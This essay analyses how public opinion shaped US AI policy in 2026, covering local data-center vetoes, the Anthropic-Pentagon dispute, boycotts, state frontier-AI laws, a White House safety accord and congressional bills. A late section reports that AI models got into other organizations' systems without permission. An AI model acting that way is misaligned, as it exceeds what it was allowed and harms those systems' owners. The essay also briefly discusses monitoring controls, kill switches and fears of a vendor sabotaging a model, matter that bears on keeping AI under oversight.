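Residents had more direct power over data centers than over most AI policy because companies needed land and local approval to build them. If most Americans want stricter testing of AI models, they have to persuade legislators to act, and super PACs and lobbyists can work against them. Residents can stop a data center without going through Congress, by getting local officials to reject it or, in many places, by forcing a vote.

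Voters had leverage because developers needed permission to build. That leverage owed little to rivalry between elite factions. In Monterey Park, California, voters banned data centers in June in a contest with no formal opposition. The developer of the proposed facility had withdrawn in March and said it wouldn't engage in the ballot fight, according to Governing. The leverage didn't come from residents' labor either, since the electricians whom the Janesville project would have needed supported it.

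Voters have this veto only where the law provides it, and the rules for using it can be demanding. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of tax incentives for a data center tried to force a referendum, but a judge ruled that the law did not allow one. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties. The Janesville petition qualified with 3,927 valid signatures, only 12 more than it needed, according to Ballotpedia.

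Companies can also build somewhere else. Cassville, a Wisconsin town near a high-voltage power line, banned data centers for up to two years after a developer showed interest. The town's attorney, Eric Hagen, told Civic Media (2026) that the developer was looking for "the lowest-hanging fruit with the least amount of regulations" and was also considering Indiana and North Dakota. Milwaukee's main business association warned that Janesville's referendum requirement could send investment elsewhere. If a developer leaves, people who simply don't want a data center nearby get what they wanted, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to change how the industry behaves, because the developer may find another town that asks for less.

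Data centers get harder to build as more towns refuse them because refusal, as Gene Sharp argued, works when people do it together. Good sites need a lot of land close to a lot of power, and each ban leaves fewer of them, so the remaining towns can ask developers for more. There are some signs that this has started. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* reports that John McWilliams, who studies data centers for the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, said local opposition was slowing the market and making some developers rethink their sites. Shares in several AI and data center companies fell after the election, although investors were also reacting to a Congress they expected to regulate more.

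Campaigners in Ohio want to ban large data centers statewide. Their constitutional amendment needed 413,487 signatures and did not reach the 2026 ballot, so they are aiming for 2027. In the meantime, they have asked the legislature for a 12-month moratorium. If they succeed, Ohio towns will no longer have to worry about losing projects to each other, but developers could still build in Indiana.

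## How did the public figure in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Neither side needed the public's permission, whereas voters could block a data center because the developer needed their town's permission. Both sides still appealed to the public, and people responded by switching apps, joining a boycott and signing open letters.

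### Two limits in a contract

The fullest account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or switch it off.

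That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

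The Pentagon replied that a supplier may not set military policy, and it had a point. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. No commander would want to depend on that during an operation. However, the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

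On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

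### The blacklisting and OpenAI's deal

The next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The law he relied on is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Amodei said the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries, according to TechInformed.

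The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's post. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. If the limits were similar, the Pentagon must have objected to something else. Amodei thought they were different, and in a leaked memo to his staff he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his contract.

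### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled most of them illegal on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to defend itself beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

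The government changed part of its case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the military had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin saw no evidence for this fear.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and upheld its action under the second law on September 25 by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

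On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, while the request was still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

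### Why argue in public?

Anthropic's behavior fits Schattschneider's account of how the losing side in a conflict tries to draw in the public. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January and in a New York Times interview on February 12. Two days after his private meeting with Hegseth, he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. After the blacklisting, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

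The Pentagon's behavior is harder to explain. It could have ended the contract quietly, and in theory the side likely to win a fight keeps it private. Instead, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" on social media before his department had begun the formal process of labeling the company a risk. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, its most important audience was other companies, just as Fairshake's was other legislators when it boasted of defeating Sherrod Brown. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

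Hegseth also appealed to voters, writing in his post that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a decent argument against giving a company a say in military operations, but not for barring a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

Going public had mixed results for Anthropic. Michael complained in his memo justifying the label that the company had used the talks for its own "public relations" and had become increasingly hostile "through the press", so the publicity probably helped bring on the punishment. It also helped Anthropic fight the punishment in California, because Lin treated these complaints as direct evidence of retaliation. A company that had refused in private might have lost only its contract, but it would have had a much weaker free speech case if the government had blacklisted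 it.

### What the polls found

Most people knew little about the dispute at its height. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF (2026) reports that 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. Still, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees, and 53% said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

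Anthropic's position was popular, but the company had less support in its quarrel with Hegseth. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12 and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over him. In the ITIF poll, Republicans who knew about the dispute were closely split, with 44% calling the Pentagon's position necessary for national security and 39% calling it overreach. Trump had not yet called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when that poll was taken, so later polls may have found a wider gap between the parties.

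Advocates also used polls in the dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned a survey in early March and announced that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. ARI (2026) reports that a group of former defense and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the blacklisting. One of them was Brad Carson, whose nonprofit receives some of its funding from Anthropic.

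### Leaving ChatGPT

Customers reacted faster than Congress. Claude became the top iPhone app in the United States on Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app use, found that deletions of ChatGPT jumped that day. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* cites an estimate by Appfigures, a similar firm, that Claude's daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a surge in one-star reviews.

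A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It claimed 1.5 million participants, according to Machine Herald's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Signs Pentagon Deal* (2026), a story written by an AI model. That number is much weaker evidence than the estimates from app-tracking firms, though neither comes from audited company figures.

| What changed | Size of the change | Where the number comes from |
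|---|---|---|
| Claude's US downloads, February 27 | Up 37% | App data, as given by The Daily Star |
| Claude's US downloads, February 28 | Up 51% | App data, as given by The Daily Star |
| ChatGPT's downloads, February 28 | Down 13% | App data, as given by The Daily Star |
| US deletions of ChatGPT, February 28 | Up 295% | Sensor Tower |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store, February 28 | Up 775% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
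| People taking part in QuitGPT | 1.5 million | The campaign, as given by Machine Herald |
| New followers of the quitGPT Instagram account | About 10,000 | The account's operator, as given by Axios |

The 295% is measured against a small base, because few people delete any app on a normal day. Sensor Tower found that deletions averaged three times their usual level from February 28 to March 3. If one user in a thousand normally deletes ChatGPT each day, OpenAI would have lost an extra 0.8% of its American users over those four days, and some of them probably came back.

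ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reported that ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide despite the backlash. Even if QuitGPT's claim was accurate and all its participants had been daily mobile users, they would have been about 0.6% of that total. Deletions also don't measure cancellations, because someone can delete the app and keep paying for it. Losing paying subscribers would have hurt OpenAI most, but the only figure that comes close to measuring that loss is QuitGPT's own.

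### A comparison from the Super Bowl

Three weeks before the blacklisting, OpenAI and Anthropic had competed for customers over advertising, without mentioning the military. OpenAI had begun testing ads in a cheaper version of ChatGPT. Anthropic responded with four commercials mocking the idea of a chatbot inserting ads into conversations. Their message was that ads were coming to AI, but not to Claude, and Anthropic paid to show two of them during the Super Bowl on February 8.

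OpenAI's executives criticized Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of being "authoritarian" and of selling "an expensive product to rich people". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, wrote that the real betrayal was "control", not ads. OpenAI also advertised during the game. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, took the exchange as a sign that AI companies had started trash-talking each other.

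*Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) estimates that the campaign raised Claude's downloads from about 62,000 a day to 225,000. If the increases of 37% and 51% during the Pentagon dispute were each measured against the day before, they roughly doubled Claude's US downloads in two days. The joke about advertising therefore seems to have increased downloads by at least as large a proportion as the stand on surveillance and killing. The comparison is rough because the first increase built up over several weeks and the second started from a higher level.

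Downloads are a poor measure of how much people care about military AI. Trying a free app takes little effort, and a funny commercial or a few days of news coverage can prompt people to do it. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the Super Bowl campaign (Fortune, 2026), so the dispute was not solely responsible for its rise to first place.

The advertising fight gave customers a promise they could check for themselves, which the Pentagon dispute did not. Anthropic promised them a chatbot without ads, and they could leave if ads appeared. An ordinary user has no way to check whether the Pentagon is observing limits on surveillance in a classified system.

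### Letters from inside the companies

Employees had begun organizing before OpenAI announced its deal. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same uses Anthropic had. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* then reported nearly 1,000. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees sent a separate letter asking its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt the same limits.

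Some employees did more than sign letters. Workers at both companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. The chief executives were less friendly toward each other. Amodei accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump", and Fortune reports that Altman appeared to respond with a veiled remark about people who dislike who is in power.

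The letters had more potential force than the boycott, because a company can replace a lost subscriber much more easily than a leading researcher, but employees who sign a letter still work for the company. Google made its own Pentagon deal that spring despite its employees' objections. Fortune reported in May that organized opposition there consisted of little more than another open letter, with about 1,000 signatures. After employees protested against Project Maven, a military AI contract, in 2018, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One person told Fortune that this had made organizing harder.

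### What changed the outcome?

The public probably did not change the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, after Claude had reached the top of the app store and people had begun deleting ChatGPT. The Pentagon never accepted Anthropic's two limits. By June, it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

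The best evidence that the Pentagon might have compromised is an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. The military's wish to keep using Claude explains the email more simply than the boycott does, though the boycott had begun a few days earlier and the backlash could in theory have softened his position. The two men had been exchanging draft contract language for months, and the United States had just gone to war with Iran. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his order let the Pentagon keep using it for up to six months.

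The government also became friendlier when Anthropic had something new to offer. On April 7, the company announced that it would deploy Mythos, a powerful new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials, described in the court record as "productive and constructive." According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's order. Lin's March injunction had already removed the legal obstacle, and Mythos gave the agencies a reason to return to Anthropic.

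The courts did more than anyone else to limit the punishment. Without Lin's injunction, Anthropic would have been shut out of business with federal agencies and defense contractors. It expected that exclusion to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Separately, more than 100 business customers had asked about the risks of dealing with it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and four technology trade groups, among others. Some of these supporters were elites with their own reasons to fear a government that could blacklist a company for criticizing it, and they could make that case whether or not the public agreed.

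Public support may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep refusing, since new customers and favorable coverage offset some of the damage. It can't explain the original refusal, which came before the surge in downloads and risked far more revenue than anyone could have expected a few days of downloads to replace. The boycott can't explain OpenAI's original red lines either, because OpenAI announced them before its customers had a reason to boycott. The employees' letter was already circulating and might have influenced those red lines, as might OpenAI's wish to avoid looking less principled than Anthropic.

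Most of the measurable pressure came from customers and employees, and it fell on the companies. Customers could withhold their business from OpenAI and Google, and employees could withhold their labor. Voters had no comparable leverage over the Pentagon until the November election, and the Pentagon had found other suppliers by then.

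## Has public opinion changed AI law?

Public opinion probably helped defeat federal attempts to block state AI laws in 2025, but there is much less evidence that it has produced strict new laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no national law on the most capable AI models. Three large states had passed laws that mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices, and six companies had signed a White House accord that nobody can enforce.

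### The fight over preemption

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a 10-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules and that slowing them down would help China. Opponents talked about the people state laws protected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, represented Tennessee, which had passed a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She negotiated a weaker, five-year ban, then abandoned it because it left children and artists exposed, and proposed removing the ban altogether. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

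That vote makes the ban look less popular among senators than it was. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, voting to keep the ban would have put a senator on record supporting it with no chance of saving it. Still, almost every senator decided the ban was not worth defending in public, which suggests they expected voters to dislike it.

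The White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill, Trahan recounts, but that failed too. Transformer reported in early December 2025 that this second defeat could have lasting repercussions for the AI industry. A few days later, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and California's main AI safety law took effect in January as planned.

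The order also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules on data center infrastructure. Parents and local residents had been complaining about both issues, so opposition had at least narrowed what the White House was asking for.

### What the states passed

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by the industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which requires companies to publish their own safety plans and follow them. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

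New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened after the legislature passed it. The original bill, sponsored by Alex Bores, also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with California's. The final deal removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Bores and his allies kept one rule that was stricter than California's, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

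Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, compares the three laws in *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | What large developers must do | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
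| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027 |

These laws give the public information it did not have before, and the Illinois law adds someone to check it. None of them lets a state stop a company from releasing a model. The two bills that would have allowed that, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, got through the legislatures but not past the governors.

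The states have continued to work on AI regulation, however. Trahan reports that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with AI companies, and New York's governor now wants to build on the RAISE Act. Many of the world's top AI companies are still in California after the first laws passed, which has made later laws easier to defend.

### The White House changes course

Trump's administration began 2026 opposed to new AI rules, but by May it was expanding its testing of AI models. The Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most capable models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from his largely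 hands-off approach.

The June order asked for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing scheme. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the Biden White House had also secured voluntary testing commitments from AI companies.

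Public opinion explains this early shift poorly. When the major companies agreed to the review system at the White House in August, the administration decided not to publish it (Fortune, 2026). A government trying to reassure voters would have wanted them to see it. The abilities of new models explain the shift better. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to speed up White House discussions of federal review. JBizNews is a minor outlet, but the order's focus on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities fits its account.

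The White House had the public in mind when it dealt with data centers. In March, seven technology companies signed a nonbinding pledge there to cover their data centers' energy needs without raising other customers' bills. Trump said data centers "need some PR help", according to *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*, a brief news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX.

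### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, five weeks before the congressional elections, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed an agreement with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Brockman had funded Leading the Future, and Amodei had given money to its opponents. An appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic four days before the signing.

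Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up for their most capable models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
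3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they all carried out the accord properly, outsiders would examine their safety work more closely than California's law requires. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about 10 people would watch over it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so voters will have trouble telling whether a company has kept its word.

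One obvious reason to sign was public anxiety. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg talked there about the need to build public confidence. Trump said the executives had also agreed to give more support to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs near data centers, which he predicted would become "very popular".

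The other reason was a series of security failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats the accord as Washington's response to these failures. The incidents probably explain why the accord mentions hacking, but the approaching election better explains why the White House announced this agreement with a lunch and a press conference after keeping the August one private.

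The signers already disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Under Sacks's interpretation, the public would gain very little. But the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, which would make them much more useful to the public.

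### What Congress would want in return for preemption

Supporters of preemption in Congress have had to offer more with each attempt. In 2025, they proposed a 10-year ban on state AI laws with no national safety rules in return. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would have blocked states from regulating how companies develop models, including a California law requiring them to disclose summaries of their training data.

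In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It sorts companies into tiers by size, and each tier has to meet the requirements of the tiers below it as well as its own. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
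|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a government-licensed organization assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

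An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. In the assessment, the licensed organization has to judge whether the plan is good enough, but the standard is fairly loose. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could meet the standard and still be quite dangerous.

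The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, although the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has anything comparable.

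In return, states could no longer impose their own transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce their general laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that this would prevent a patchwork of state rules, the same argument made for the 2025 ban. Unlike that ban, this proposal would replace the state rules with federal ones that are stronger in some respects.

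Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of the most capable models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats consider it unacceptable because of preemption. Their fear is reasonable, because a state can add to its rules when a new danger appears, but under this bill everyone would have to wait for Congress or the federal agency.

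By October, several Democrats had offered alternatives. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs proposed a federal agency and an emergency switch to shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell called for constant oversight by the government and independent experts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. Some Republicans were also changing their positions. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

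### How the parties read the election

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thinks AI decided few votes in November but that the election results will determine what happens to AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, by contrast, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. There is only weak evidence that AI decided many congressional races, which favors Hashim's view of the election.

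Politicians' beliefs about the election may matter more than which version is right. Kollman argued that officials are often unsure how much voters care about an issue. An election gives them dramatic evidence, even when it is hard to interpret. If members of Congress conclude that opposing AI rules is politically dangerous, they will vote accordingly, whether or not it has actually lost anyone a seat.

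Trahan has drawn that conclusion. She wrote in December that transparency and safety requirements like those in her bill, which had once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept, were now the minimum. She is revising the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest companies and to make developers report near misses. The revised bill would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model if its developer had not done enough about a catastrophic risk. She asked for less when she needed Republican votes to pass anything, so the election has already changed what at least one politician is proposing.

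Some Republicans want to compete for the same voters. Two days after the election in which Republicans lost control of Congress, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, published an op-ed, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, arguing that the party had lost ground on AI safety (Spicer, 2026). He proposes writing the White House accord into law so that Republicans can win the issue by 2028. This is so far only a suggestion from someone out of office, but it is close to what the rivalry argument predicts, in which one party sees the other gaining public support and proposes turning an unenforceable promise into a legal requirement.

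A bill still has to get through the Senate and past the president. Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, which seems achievable. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. That seems very hard, so a strong bill probably needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks he might sign, because he hates losing and because AI companies will tone down their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency.

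Democrats may also fail to agree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes one group that wants easy wins such as national disclosure rules, another that wants audits of the most capable models and limits on chip exports, and progressives who want moratoriums and protections for workers. It quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan." The public's wishes don't settle this dispute, because people who want AI under human control could be happy with any of these programs and most of them will never read the bills.

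### Do ordinary people's preferences matter?

The best-known evidence that public opinion has little effect on American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, whose incomes were higher than 90% of the population's. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

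Gilens and Page tested how well the support of middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups predicted whether the government adopted a policy. They scaled each from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 1 would mean that going from the least support to the most raised the chance of adoption by 100 percentage points. Taken alone, middle-income support predicted adoption, with a coefficient of 0.64. When all three were in one statistical model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

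This result is weaker than its fame as proof of American oligarchy suggests, because middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same policies. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reexamined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference of about 11 policies over two decades. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Omar Bashir, 2015) also argues that a model like the original one can badly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

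Gilens and Page answer part of this well by distinguishing getting what you want from having influence. If the affluent always decided policy and middle-income Americans usually agreed with them, the middle-income group would usually get its way without having any power. The replies to Gilens and Page show that ordinary Americans get the policies they want much more often than the word "oligarchy" suggests, but they don't show that ordinary Americans' opinions cause those policies.

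The affluent people in this research are also not much like the donors in the AI contest. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is more likely to be a dentist than a venture capitalist. The finding about interest groups is more relevant to AI, and well-funded groups are on both sides of the debate over AI rules. If the public usually wins when some powerful group agrees with it, rivalry between these groups could help ordinary people by making such agreement more common, though they would still need a powerful ally for each thing they want.

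Gilens and Page also found that the government tends to leave things as they are. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The AI contest fits this pattern. Opponents of preemption had the advantage of wanting Congress to do nothing. Supporters of strict safety rules need it to act, and public support has not been enough to make it do so.

### What else could explain the changes?

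State officials had their own reasons to fight preemption. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the 2025 ban, which would have taken away some of their powers. They would probably have objected even if voters had been indifferent to AI. Their opposition may explain why so many Republican senators were willing to defy the White House. But elected officials defend their powers more confidently when voters agree with them, and a Republican governor would have found it harder to oppose Trump in defense of an unpopular AI law.

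Events explain other changes better than opinion does. The testing agreements and the June order came as models were becoming good at finding software flaws. In February, when the White House was still fighting state laws, Pew had already found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. If opinion alone had driven policy, the White House would probably have changed course sooner. More likely, new dangers changed officials' minds directly, and public anxiety then made it riskier for them to be seen doing nothing.

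Companies that favor some regulation, such as Anthropic, also shaped the laws. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish safety plans like those the leading ones had already begun to write, so they had to change little. This helps explain why the laws that passed are about disclosure and checking. Their influence doesn't explain why legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills that much of the industry opposed. Public support may have helped those bills through the legislatures, but the companies still had enough influence over the governors to get them to remove the parts the companies disliked most.

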